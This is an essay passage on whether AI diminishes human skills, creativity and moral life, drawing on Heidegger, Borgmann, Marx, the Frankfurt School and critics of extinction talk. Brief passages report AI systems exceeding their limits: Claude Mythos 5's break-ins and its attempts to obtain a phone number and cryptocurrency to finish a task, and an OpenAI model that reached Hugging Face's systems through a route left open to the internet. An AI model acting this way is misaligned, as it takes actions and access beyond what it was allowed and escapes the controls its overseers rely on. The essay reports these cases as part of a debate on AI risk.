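Creativity is closer to Wordsworth's concerns than mathematics, code or adenomas, but researchers have studied it less, and it is harder to measure. Harsh Kumar and colleagues ran two experiments in which about 1,100 people had to think of unusual uses for objects or find a word that linked three others. AI helped while it was available, but when everyone later worked alone, those who had never had its help did at least as well as those who had, and sometimes better.

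Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a different drawback when they gave about 300 people the chance to use AI ideas for a short story. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas better written and more enjoyable, particularly those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more alike. Rousseau had complained that all minds seemed to come from the same mould. Each writer in the study gained something, but only somebody who read many of the stories would have noticed the loss of variety.

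The evidence is weaker for relationships. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied nearly a thousand ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who used it most each day were lonelier and spent less time with other people. But lonely people may turn to chatbots more, so heavy use may not be the cause.

Many people share the Romantic fear anyway. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 53% expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively and 16% expected it to improve it. Half expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5% expected an improvement. People don't reliably predict their own psychology, as the Turkish pupils showed when they overestimated what they had learned. But the poll makes it hard to dismiss the fear as one that only poets have.

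Moral judgment may be the most important ability that researchers have barely tested. In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, Green takes up Shannon Vallor's idea of moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill through lack of practice, which is close to Nir Eisikovits's worry about passing judgments to algorithms. A manager who has dismissed someone face to face may understand what she is doing better than one who approves a list that an AI prepared. The idea is plausible by analogy with other skills, but practice can also harden people. A judge who has sentenced thousands of defendants may be less merciful than a beginner. Practice tends to improve an ability when people find out whether they were right, and they often never find that out about a moral decision.

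### Heirs of the Romantics

In June 2026, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning research organisation in Washington, published the founding document of its new Council on AI Ethics. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026) explains that the council is modelled on the bioethics council that Leon Kass led under President George W. Bush. Its principal author, Brian J. A. Boyd, thinks people should have a better answer to "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" before asking what to do about AI.

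The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, by a scholar who had commented on a draft, reports that the council's members agree on the importance of in-person care and of habits in moral life, and that they oppose transhumanism. They worry about people offloading memory, shared understanding, agency and love as well as tasks. They accept that AI can advance science, but distinguish this from learning to think like a scientist. They borrow the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's phrase "plastic flower syndrome" for becoming so used to an imitation that the real thing is surprising. The scholar recognised this in herself when a voice on a customer service line turned out to be human.

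The council's emphasis on habits fits the experiments fairly well, because the same AI can help or harm a learner depending on what the learner still has to do. The worry about care is harder to assess. A robot that never gets tired or impatient might make us less tolerant of human carers who do, though it might also give an exhausted daughter enough rest to be kind to her father. The Hastings Center's reviewer admits she appreciates an AI that shows empathy, since people and institutions don't always show it.

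Gregory Conti (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, goes further. He thinks that AI is already making society less free, people less virtuous and culture worse, and that politicians overlook this when they argue about jobs and extinction. He objects above all to AI that imitates human personality and competes with human writers and artists, and he wants to limit its spread. Redistributing the profits or nationalising the companies would not satisfy him, because people would still be talking to the same machines. His proposal would also take away the Harvard tutor if it talked enough like a person, so he needs to explain why its students would be better off without it.

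The English writer Paul Kingsnorth is the purest Romantic of the three. He was an environmental activist before he joined the Orthodox Church, and he lives in rural Ireland. In *Against the Machine* (2025) he argues that technology, money and state power have merged into a single system, the Machine, that uproots people from everything that used to give them a place in the world. He says traditional cultures rested on past, people, place and prayer, and the Machine has replaced these with science, the self, sex and the screen. He suspects AI is more than a tool, and takes seriously the idea that its builders are summoning a spiritual power they don't understand.

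Kingsnorth does not expect to defeat the Machine. He recommends a kind of asceticism in which each person chooses which technologies to refuse and sticks to that choice. Some might give up smartphones or AI, and a few might give up nearly everything. This respects people's freedom, but it is hard to do alone. A pupil who insists on solving every problem unaided may get lower homework marks than classmates who use AI, and her teacher may never know why. Schools can fix this more easily than pupils can, for example by setting exams without AI.

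It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against Kingsnorth. If AI weakens people's skills, he can say the Machine is diminishing them, and if an AI tutor improves their skills, he can say the Machine is training them for its own purposes. He could fairly answer that he never based his case on test scores, since a highly skilled person can still lack a home, gods and a sense of purpose. In his view the Machine includes both devices and a human wish to control everything, which someone could still have after throwing away every screen.

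## What danger did Heidegger see in technology, and does it apply to AI?

Long before Kingsnorth wrote about the Machine, Heidegger argued in detail in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) that the danger of technology lies fundamentally in how modern people see the world, not in any particular device. He thought they had begun to see it this way before they built the machines.

### A river as a supply of power

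Heidegger accepts that the ordinary definition of technology, a human activity that provides means to ends, is correct even for a radar station. If the definition were complete, our only problem would be to master our tools, but he thinks it leaves out something more basic. Before people can make anything, they must already see materials and purposes in a certain way. A Greek silversmith who made a chalice considered the silver, the shape and the sacrifice it was for, and brought them together in one vessel. Heidegger calls any way in which things become apparent to people a "revealing", and he thinks technology is one of them.

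Heidegger argues that modern technology reveals things by making demands on them. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy, whereas a mining company treats a valley as a coal deposit and stockpiles the coal until a factory needs steam. In his best-known example, a power station turns the Rhine, which an old wooden bridge had simply crossed, into a supplier of water pressure. He says that even as a river in a landscape, the Rhine is now there for tour groups sent by the holiday industry.

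Heidegger calls things standing-reserve (*Bestand*) when people see them as stock on call. An airliner on a runway is there to guarantee transport, and every part of it has to be ready for take-off, even though it looks like an object in its own right. Enframing is his term for seeing everything this way, and he thinks nobody decided to start doing so. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now works for an industry that needs cellulose for paper. Publishers need the paper for magazines, which supply public opinion on demand.

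### Why he thought this worse than the bomb

Heidegger saw two parts to the danger. People who see everything only as stock come close to being stock themselves, and he saw signs of this in phrases such as "human resources" and the "supply of patients for a clinic". At the same time, they think of themselves as "lord of the earth" and believe that everything they meet is their own product. A manager who runs her department from a screen of performance figures may feel in full control, which makes it harder for her to notice that her own figures appear on somebody else's screen.

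People can also forget that their way of looking at the world is one of several. Someone who uses the Rhine for electricity but also loves Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn to the river can still move between two ways of seeing it, but not if they think the hymn merely expresses feelings about a supply of water. In *The Turning*, Heidegger (1962) adds that enframing is the danger but does not appear to be one.

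For these reasons he denied that the main threat comes from lethal machines. In a 1955 speech in his home town, he said that people would face a far greater danger than nuclear annihilation precisely when the risk of a third world war had passed.

Heidegger's claim is hard to accept as a ranking of outcomes. If everybody died, nobody would be left to see the Rhine as anything, so extinction would also destroy what he wanted to save. The claim is more convincing as a warning about what people neglect. Governments negotiate over bombs because everyone can see what a bomb does, but they give no such attention to changes in how people see rivers.

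The philosopher Iain Thomson defends the ranking better in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025). He takes the "greatest danger" to be that enframing becomes permanent, perhaps because people re-engineer themselves until they can no longer see things any other way. On this reading, Heidegger feared a permanent loss of human potential, as Bostrom does, but the two would disagree about which potential matters. Bostrom thinks a civilisation should hope to reach near-complete control over nature, and Heidegger would have seen that hope as an expression of the outlook he feared.

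### The saving power

Heidegger quotes two lines in which Hölderlin says that where danger is, "the saving power" grows too. Heidegger thinks that people who recognise enframing as one way of seeing learn that there are others, and that things can show up only because there are people for them to show up to. They learn this by looking closely at technology, so condemning it or running away from it would not help. He does not predict that this insight will rescue them, and he thinks no human effort can remove the danger directly. A government programme to correct everyone's outlook, for example, would treat that outlook as one more thing to manage. He hopes art might help, because artists also bring things to light, but he says no one can tell whether it will.

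In the 1955 speech, he made the same point with a simpler contrast. In calculative thinking, people work out how to reach a given goal, with or without numbers. In meditative thinking, they ask what the goal means and why it matters. A hospital director thinks calculatively when she compares the prices of two scanners, and meditatively when she asks what a hospital is for. Heidegger said that people need both, but he feared they would come to accept calculation as the only kind of thinking.

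Heidegger recommended an attitude he called *Gelassenheit*, usually translated as "releasement". People who have it use devices but remain able to put them down. This is good advice for someone who checks her phone too often. It helps a warehouse worker less if her employer times every movement, because she can't switch off the timer, whatever her attitude to it.

### The hearth and the boiler

Albert Borgmann, a German-born American philosopher, credited Heidegger with showing him the problem, but he wrote about household objects instead of the history of being. *The Difference Between Things and Devices* (Borgmann, 1984) compares a wood stove with central heating. To keep warm in Montana a century earlier, a family had to fell trees, split and stack the logs, and light the stove every morning. Some rooms stayed cold, and the house might burn down. But the stove also gave the family a place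 to gather and each member a job to do, and kept them in touch with the seasons.

Central heating supplies warmth and nothing else. Borgmann calls this warmth "available", meaning that it is instant, safe, easy to get and present in every room. He divides a device into its commodity, the thing people want from it, and its machinery, which produces the commodity out of sight. An engineer could replace an oil boiler with a gas one, and the people upstairs would hardly notice. Borgmann uses the term "device paradigm" for this pattern, in which the commodity keeps getting easier to obtain and the machinery easier to ignore.

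Borgmann admits that people often experienced work such as lighting the stove on a freezing morning as a burden. Those who had to do it were probably delighted with the boiler. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* explains that he distinguished bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as cooking a meal and sharing it with friends. He wanted people to use devices less without giving them up. The distinction between good and bad burdens is sensible, but the same burden, such as chopping wood, can be good for someone with a free Saturday and bad for someone with a bad back.

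A chatbot is a very clear example of what Borgmann calls a device. The commodity it supplies is words, and even its makers understand little of its machinery. Suppose a man asks one to write the speech for his father's funeral. He gets a good speech in a minute, but misses an evening of looking through photographs and ringing his aunts for stories. The experiments on skill tested whether people learn less when AI does the work, but Borgmann would count missing that evening as a loss even if the man's writing never suffered.

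### Optimisation applied to everything

Thomson thinks enframing now takes the form of an "optimization imperative", a drive to get the most for the least. He gives the example of students who cheat with AI, which is rational if a degree is a way to get the best-paid job for the least work. Better detection doesn't remove that reason to cheat. Thomson expects the problem to disappear once teachers show students that education develops their abilities and helps them live meaningful lives. He is too hopeful, since a student who believes this may still cheat when several essays are due at once. But he is right that a university that advertises its graduates' salaries has little reason to complain when students treat a degree as a route to a well-paid job.

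Thomson also recalls that his teacher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of early AI, used to tell students that the danger isn't that computers will become more like us, but that we will become more like them. Thomson imagines readers ordering stories from an AI in the style of their favourite authors, with themselves as the hero. The stories might be only 70% as good as the real thing, and people might gradually stop minding.

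Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, looks for enframing in the mathematics of machine learning. Engineers train a model by choosing a number that measures its errors and letting a computer adjust the model until that number is small. The choice of number can matter a great deal. Suppose half the patients with some illness recover in 2 days and half in 10. A common measure is the average of the squared errors, which gives these results:

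predicting 6 days: (4² + 4²) ÷ 2 = 16

predicting 2 days: (0² + 8²) ÷ 2 = 32

The model will therefore predict 6 days, which is wrong for every patient. Shakeri acknowledges that better methods can predict both groups, but argues that these still turn everything into quantities that a computer can trade off. For example, engineers who want a fair model may train it to minimise its errors while keeping the gap between two groups of people below a limit. Fairness then becomes something to balance against accuracy. Language models also put things on a common scale. To weigh how much each earlier word bears on the next one, they give it a share of a fixed total, so one word can gain weight only if others lose it.

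These observations about the mathematics are right, but a common scale doesn't by itself change anyone's outlook. Parents can measure bathwater and a child's fever in the same degrees without thinking the child and the water are alike. The outlook changes when people base their decisions on the number alone. One of Shakeri's cases is a medical program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. Somebody at the hospital had to choose cost as the target and accept the results.

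### Can something think if it cannot die?

Followers of Heidegger make two independent claims about AI: that machines cannot truly think, because nothing matters to them, and that using machines changes how people see the world. The power station changed how people saw the Rhine even though it could not think, and a machine that cared deeply about us might still encourage us to see one another as resources to be used.

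The claim about thinking comes from Heidegger's early work, where he argued that care (*Sorge*) is the basic structure of human existence. In his view, people understand the world because things in it matter to them, and their choices are urgent because they will die. Thomson writes that chairs don't care about anyone, and that language models likewise have no subjective experience. Shakeri calls the attempt to build artificial general intelligence a category mistake and concludes that a model cannot care unless it can rot.

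AI's achievements in 2026 cast doubt on this claim. Thomson expected AI's creative work to stay far below the best human work for the foreseeable future, and his evidence included two terrible philosophy jokes by GPT-4. Since then, the ideas in AI's mathematical proofs have surprised even experts. Fiction is harder to judge. If AI novels became as good as the best human ones, readers would no longer be settling for 70%, but those who order their own stories might still never read a book that changed their taste.

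A Heideggerian can reply that even a brilliant proof is only calculation, because real thinking requires care. No achievement could refute that, so we can't use it to predict what machines will be unable to do. Shakeri grants the engineering successes and makes a claim that evidence could count against, that an AI has no means of questioning its own objective. The break-ins by Anthropic's models give this only mixed support, since Claude Mythos 5 ignored many signs that its targets were real but stopped in reruns once the evidence was unambiguous. Shakeri could say that training had just given it a second objective, such as avoiding real harm. But parents give children objectives too, and we don't say that a child who learned not to steal can't question a plan to rob a shop.

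The claim that caring requires mortality is also doubtful. A woman who could never die would still be afraid for a daughter who could. She might feel less urgency about her own plans, because she could always carry them out later, but that would not make her indifferent.

Shakeri recommends treating AI as an instrument, like a hammer, and leaving irreversible decisions to people, who have to live with the consequences. On this view, alignment is a pseudo-problem and engineers only have to calibrate the tool. The advice about decisions is reasonable, but unlike a hammer, an AI system may try to get a phone number and cryptocurrency when it can't otherwise finish a task. Heidegger might also have objected to the comparison, since he thought technology has the greatest hold over people who regard it as neutral.

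Nothing AI did in 2026 counts against the claim that machines change how people see the world. More capable systems give people more occasions to see things as raw material. When OpenAI ran its model on thousands of open problems, it treated mathematics somewhat as a mining company treats a mountain. Yet the results also led mathematicians to ask what their subject was for. Heidegger might have recognised in this questioning what he called "the saving power". But these are anecdotes about a small profession that was already unusually reflective.

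### One essence or many devices?

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg objects in *Questioning Technology* (1999) that Heidegger treats all modern technology as having a single essence, a view so abstract that it leaves him unable to distinguish electricity from atom bombs. The worst example comes from a 1949 lecture, an early version of "The Question Concerning Technology", in which Heidegger said that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers.

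Heidegger uses "enframing" to mean a way of approaching things, not a general category that includes turbines and radio transmitters, so the same machine could have a place in a different way of life. Thomson adds that a camera or a synthesiser can help people notice or express something they would otherwise have missed. These points answer the charge that Heidegger condemns every device, but they don't help anyone decide which devices to build. His theory also puts combine harvesters and gas chambers under one heading, which overlooks the most important difference between them.

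Other philosophers have studied devices one at a time. The American philosopher Don Ihde distinguished a pair of glasses, which you look through, from a thermometer, which you have to read. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek wrote that an ultrasound scan in pregnancy shows the foetus as a possible patient, with measurements that may be normal or abnormal, and makes the parents responsible for a decision they would not otherwise have faced. His example supports Heidegger's idea that technology changes how things appear to us. But the change comes from this particular machine, and doctors can influence it by deciding what to measure and what to tell the parents. The effects of AI also depend on the particular system. A tutor that gives hints and a chatbot that gives answers teach a pupil to see a mathematics problem differently.

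Borgmann would reply that judging devices case by case misses the overall pattern. Each appliance in a house may be a sensible purchase, yet the family may find that they never sit in the same room. That is a good reason to consider the appliances' combined effect as well. But to change anything, the family will still have to work out what effect each appliance had.

### Could anything count against it?

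Heidegger's thesis is difficult to test. Machines came more than a century after modern physics, which seems to conflict with his claim that technology's way of seeing came first. He replies that physicists were already treating nature as a system of forces to calculate in advance. That may be true, but it would take historical evidence to show that this outlook, more than cheap coal or high wages, led people to build steam engines.

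Two recent decisions about rivers are some evidence against Heidegger's gloomier statements. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, as the Māori who regard it as an ancestor had long wanted. In 2024 workers finished removing four hydroelectric dams from the Klamath River in the western United States, after a long campaign by Native American tribes. Some officials probably did just find the salmon more valuable than the electricity, as a follower of Heidegger could object, but the tribes and the Māori did not talk about their rivers as stock. If every such case still counts as enframing, then nothing could count against the thesis.

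Researchers could test a smaller version of Heidegger's thesis by having some managers choose staff with an AI score and others without one, and later asking both groups to describe the candidates. If the managers who saw scores remembered less about the people, that would support the claim that AI changes how we see one another. Heidegger would probably say that the experiment misses the point, because both groups already live under enframing. That reply would make his thesis an interpretation of a whole age. It may still help people notice things, as a good history does, but it can't support a forecast that every other way of seeing will disappear.

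### Heidegger and the Nazis

Heidegger joined the Nazi party in 1933, when he was rector of Freiburg University, and remained a member until 1945. His private notebooks, which began to appear in print in 2014, contain antisemitic passages. Thomson, who is sympathetic to him, argues that Heidegger always rejected the Nazis' biological racism and vainly hoped to lead their movement in a better direction. According to Thomson, Nazi eugenics was where Heidegger first recognised people treating human beings as material to control.

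Heidegger's politics and his philosophy are connected, though an argument can be sound whoever makes it, and many of his readers have firmly opposed Nazism. In the notebooks he attributes a special gift for calculation to Jews, using one of his central ideas to slander the people his party was persecuting. His remark about gas chambers treats a crime as a symptom of the age and leaves out who killed whom. The idea that nobody chose enframing was also convenient for him, because he had his own choices to explain. Readers can share his worry and still ask who is responsible. Anders, a Jewish former student of Heidegger's who fled Germany in 1933, later exchanged letters with one of the Hiroshima airmen about the airman's guilt.

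## Is the threat the technology or the society that directs it?

Heidegger thought that nobody had chosen the modern way of seeing the world. Karl Marx, who wrote before him, argued instead that machines harmed workers because owners used them to make a profit, and that the same machines could serve everyone in a different society. The critical theorists of the twentieth century shared Marx's suspicion of owners, but they were less sure that the machines themselves were harmless.

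### Marx on work and machines

In his Paris manuscripts of 1844, Marx described four ways wage labour separates people from something that ought to be their own.

- **The product.** A weaver makes cloth that belongs to the mill owner, who spends the profit on more looms and so gains more power over her.
- **The activity.** Somebody else sets her pace and her methods, and she feels like herself only when she goes home.
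- **Her human powers.** Marx thought that people, unlike other animals, can freely plan what they make and create things they don't immediately need. Wage labour reduces this ability to a way of staying alive.
- **Other people.** She meets them as competitors for a job, or as the employer who profits from her work.

Marx thought higher wages would not solve these problems and would only be "better payment for the slave". His argument could therefore apply to a well-paid programmer who used to write code and now spends her days approving code written by an AI. The argument is weakest in its assumption that a fully human life includes free and creative work, since plenty of people would happily take a dull job with short hours and do creative things at the weekend.

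In *Capital* (1867), Marx explained why labour-saving machines had not given workers an easier life. A craftsman uses a tool, he wrote, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him". A machine loses value with age whether or not it is running, and a better model may soon make it obsolete, so its owner wants to run it day and night. Operating it takes little strength, so he can hire women and children for lower wages. The workers it replaces then compete for the remaining jobs, which keeps wages down.

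Marx thought machinery in itself shortens and lightens work, and he said workers had needed time to learn to attack the way capital used machines rather than the machines themselves. British history partly supports him, since the mills stayed in business after Parliament limited the factory day of women and young people to ten hours in 1847. But Marx also wrote that one could write a whole history of inventions made only to give owners weapons against strikes. If an engineer designs a machine to break a strike, the harm comes partly from its design and not only from how somebody uses it.

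In the *Grundrisse*, a set of notebooks from 1857 and 1858, Marx imagined production so automatic that workers only watch and regulate it. Wealth would then depend more on a society's scientific knowledge than on hours of labour, and people could have time to develop themselves. He did not expect owners to give them this time voluntarily.

### Odysseus at the mast

Marx expected workers to take over the factories, but Germany, one of the most advanced industrial countries, turned to Hitler. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, two German philosophers who had fled to the United States, concluded that something was wrong with the kind of reason industrial societies admired.

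In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Horkheimer distinguished objective reason, which judges whether an aim is worth pursuing, from instrumental reason, which only finds efficient means. An official who reasons only instrumentally can work out the cheapest way to move a million people by rail, but cannot judge whether they should be moved. Horkheimer thought modern philosophers had largely abandoned objective reason. Without it, justice becomes one preference among others, and the powerful can impose their own preferences.

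Many philosophers since David Hume have denied that reason can choose our ultimate ends, and most of them did not support tyranny. A person can oppose murder out of sympathy without proving that murder is irrational. Horkheimer's distinction is still useful for thinking about AI. An engineer who perfectly aligned a system with its owner's goals would have perfected instrumental reason, but the owner would still choose the goals.

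In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, first circulated in 1944, Horkheimer and Adorno tried to explain how reason had become a means of control. They argued that people who fear nature learn to control it by treating it as something they can measure and predict. To do this they must also control themselves, suppressing impulses and putting off pleasures, and they must make others work. The habit of control outlasts the fear, and eventually people apply it to everything, including one another, and forget the happiness they were trying to secure.

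Horkheimer and Adorno take their illustration from the *Odyssey*. The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, so Odysseus plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast while they row past. He hears the song and begs to be released, but they only tie him tighter. Horkheimer and Adorno compare him to an employer who can enjoy beauty, as at a concert, only because it no longer affects what he does. His rowers are like factory workers, who do the work and get none of the enjoyment, and all of them survive by giving up part of what makes survival worthwhile.

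An interpretation of a poem can't show what caused the disasters of the twentieth century. Self-control also differs from domination, since a woman who gives up smoking oppresses nobody. And the Sirens really were dangerous, so a sailor might well have approved of the plan and still questioned who got which job. Somebody had to row with wax in his ears, but the danger didn't require Odysseus to be the one who heard the song.

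### Comfortable unfreedom

Herbert Marcuse, a former student of Heidegger's and a colleague of Horkheimer's, argued that advanced industrial societies dominated people in ways hardly anyone felt. He opened *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) by describing "a comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom" in these societies. Industry supplied Americans with cars and television sets, and advertisers made them want more. People who are content with what their society sells have little reason to imagine a different society. If a worker and his boss enjoy the same television programme, Marcuse argued, this shows how far the worker has come to share the needs that keep the existing order going, not that class has disappeared.

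Marcuse called needs false if powerful interests impose them on people in ways that prolong toil and injustice. He thought people must ultimately decide for themselves which needs are false, but only once they are free to do so. This lets a theorist set aside what satisfied customers think until society has changed. A better test would be whether people keep a wish after they learn how they came by it. Someone who discovers that a company designed an app to be hard to put down may want to use it less. People in the comfortable world described earlier might pass or fail this test, so their contentment alone can't show that they are free.

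Marcuse also had hopes for automation. He thought that if machines did nearly all the necessary work, people could organise their lives around free time instead of earning a living. He expected resistance from employers, whose power depends on people needing jobs, and from unions, whose members would lose theirs. AI makes such machinery much easier to imagine, but someone would still have to decide how people without jobs get an income.

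### Habermas's two corrections

Marcuse speculated that a free society might develop a different science and technology, which would treat nature as a partner. Habermas disagreed in his 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'". He argued that people have always used tools to extend their hands, legs, eyes and eventually brains, and that any society that lives by work will need to do this. He saw technology as a project of the whole human species, which a better society could not simply replace with another.

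Habermas distinguished work, in which people look for effective means to an end, from interaction, in which they have to agree on norms. In his account, the harm begins when experts treat a question about how people want to live as a technical problem. An engineer can calculate how many minutes a new road will save, but not whether those minutes are worth a quiet neighbourhood. If her figures decide the matter, the residents lose their say even though nobody has forbidden them to speak. Habermas thought the ideology behind such decisions was harder to resist than older ones because it looks like competence. An AI that planned roads better than any engineer would make it even harder to resist.

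Habermas made his other correction in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). He argued that if all reasoning is domination in disguise, then so is Horkheimer and Adorno's own, and nobody has grounds to believe them. They had noticed the problem, and in their preface they admit to assuming that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking.

Habermas tried to supply the missing grounds. He argued that people who argue sincerely already assume that the better argument should win and that nobody should silence anyone else. Real debates seldom work like this, especially when one participant owns the media outlet, but we can use the assumption to explain what is wrong with them. Someone who rejects reason altogether has no standard by which to judge these debates.

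### Can users redesign the machine?

Andrew Feenberg, who studied with Marcuse, thinks Habermas conceded too much by treating technology as a neutral extension of the body, because citizens could then discuss what to use it for but would have no say in how it works. He argues that engineers can nearly always solve a problem in several ways, and that social assumptions help determine which one they choose. He calls the assumptions built into a design its "technical code". For example, nineteenth-century manufacturers built some machines at a height that suited children. After the law took children out of the factories, machines for adults seemed the obvious design.

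Public pressure can change how technology is designed and used. Boilers on American steamboats exploded for decades and killed thousands of people while owners complained about the cost of safer ones. Congress imposed stricter standards in 1852, and engineers came to regard any boiler that didn't meet those standards as a bad one. In the 1980s the French telephone service gave households small terminals, called Minitels, for looking up information. Users turned the system into a network for sending messages, many of them flirtatious. In the United States, AIDS patients persuaded researchers to change clinical trials so that more people could get experimental drugs.

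These cases show that the public can improve on what experts and owners first offer. People may be less able to do this with a large AI model, because they can change how they use it but usually can't retrain it. Improvements could also come too late. The steamboat passengers' deaths eventually led to a safer boiler, but if an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to write a new safety standard.

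### Who gains from talk of extinction?

Several critics of AI companies combine these ideas into one charge, that talk of human extinction hides the power these companies already have.

James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), calls talk of superintelligence "a sophisticated apparatus of power". He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe become humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and few decision-makers. Meanwhile, the public overlooks Amazon's warehouse workers, whose handheld devices dictate their movements, and the moderators who look at images of abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them. He thinks even the word "alignment" makes a political problem sound technical, a complaint similar to Habermas's.

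O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from OpenAI. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan's evidence about governments is weaker. He cites an American executive order that placed its strictest requirements on the largest models, but President Trump had revoked it in January 2025. He also describes early theories of superintelligence as "utterly disconnected from the actual development of AI systems", a claim that is harder to defend now that Claude Mythos 5 has tried to find a phone number and cryptocurrency.

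In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the British science writer Philip Ball examines the news coverage after a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. Ball was dismayed that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from. He says the industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it.

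In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published three weeks earlier, Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but objects that talk of AI "going rogue" misdirects responsibility. When an OpenAI model reached the systems of Hugging Face, engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left it a route to the internet. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the company "did not have proper security measures in place". This is a fair correction to the headlines, but MIRI could accept all of it. If containing a dangerous system depends on careful engineering, carelessness of this kind increases the danger.

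### Eugenics and the spacecraft

In a 2024 paper on the source of the industry's ambitions, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were an optimistic group of transhumanists in the 1990s, singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves beyond human understanding, and cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a mostly online movement for clearer thinking, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

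DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute Gebru founded, traces the drive to build AI with general human abilities to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". In another piece titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper on the seven movements in the bundle. According to Gebru and Torres, the movements all descend from eugenics through transhumanism, promise paradise while warning of an apocalypse, and attract people who are preoccupied with IQ and often hold discriminatory attitudes. The movements also share billionaire supporters, who have paid for much of the race to build such an AI.

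Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics, and nobody rejects a statistical test for that reason. Transhumanism's link to eugenics is a good reason to look for contempt towards the less gifted, such as James Watson's remark about the "lower 10 percent", but it can't show that a forecast about AI is wrong.

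Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* objects that the label lumps together diverse ideas. The label covers both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to build it as fast as possible. Torres has replied that effective altruists and accelerationists have nearly identical visions of the future. The two groups may well agree about the distant future and still disagree about whether a company should build its next model.

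Besides their historical argument, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it must carry, but nobody can list the tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a defined purpose instead. MIRI would agree that present tests are inadequate, though it worries about a different failure.

Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, uses Horkheimer and Adorno to criticize Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk. They held that enlightened thinkers replaced the old myths with a new one by treating mathematics as an unquestionable authority. Højme sees an example in Parfit's comparison of wars that kill nearly everyone with wars that kill everyone. He thinks calculations about "Earth-originating intelligent life" leave out actual lives, particularly those society would not mourn. He imagines an asteroid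 six months away and a few spacecraft that could carry people to a colony. The seats would probably go to the rich, the powerful and the well connected.

He is probably right about the seats, and anyone who talks of saving humanity should say which people they mean. But the example depends on the spacecraft being unable to save everyone. Deflecting the asteroid would save the poor along with the rich, and preventing a misaligned AI from killing everyone would be more like deflecting the asteroid than escaping it. The case for preventing it also doesn't need Parfit's premise, since the people now alive are reason enough.

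### Did the companies invent the danger?

The AI researcher David Krueger answered this kind of criticism before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2026, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He called the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because "these concerns go back decades". O'Sullivan's own history supports him, since it includes the mathematician Irving John Good, who wrote about self-improving machines in the 1960s, and Yudkowsky's institute, which is older than OpenAI or Anthropic. Samuel Butler warned about machine successors in 1863.

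But companies can use an old idea for a new purpose. Krueger himself accepts that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the risks to promote their products, and says that some people in the industry want to make a great deal of money. Marx's followers hold that even sincere beliefs can form an ideology that suits those in power. For example, a researcher may honestly fear superintelligence, conclude that a careful company should build it first, and so help to justify a race that makes investors rich. If Musk's testimony is accurate, OpenAI began with such a fear.

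During the Cold War, nuclear weapons could destroy cities, but the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that John F. Kennedy campaigned on in 1960 did not exist. Voters would have been wrong to infer from the exaggeration that the bombs were harmless. Similarly, AI could be capable of killing everyone while companies profit from saying so. Torres seems to accept something like this. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) accuses the companies of deploying "extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people".

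Fear of extinction is also probably not the industry's most useful message. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. They think ChatGPT's success explains the rise in AI investment better than talk of doom does. Some investors instead warn of the danger of slowing AI down. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and compared preventable deaths from such a delay to murder.

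The critics' claim that thinking about extinction makes people neglect present harms is easier to test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. Swoboda and colleagues add that in 2024 California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, but the governor's decisions are on the public record.

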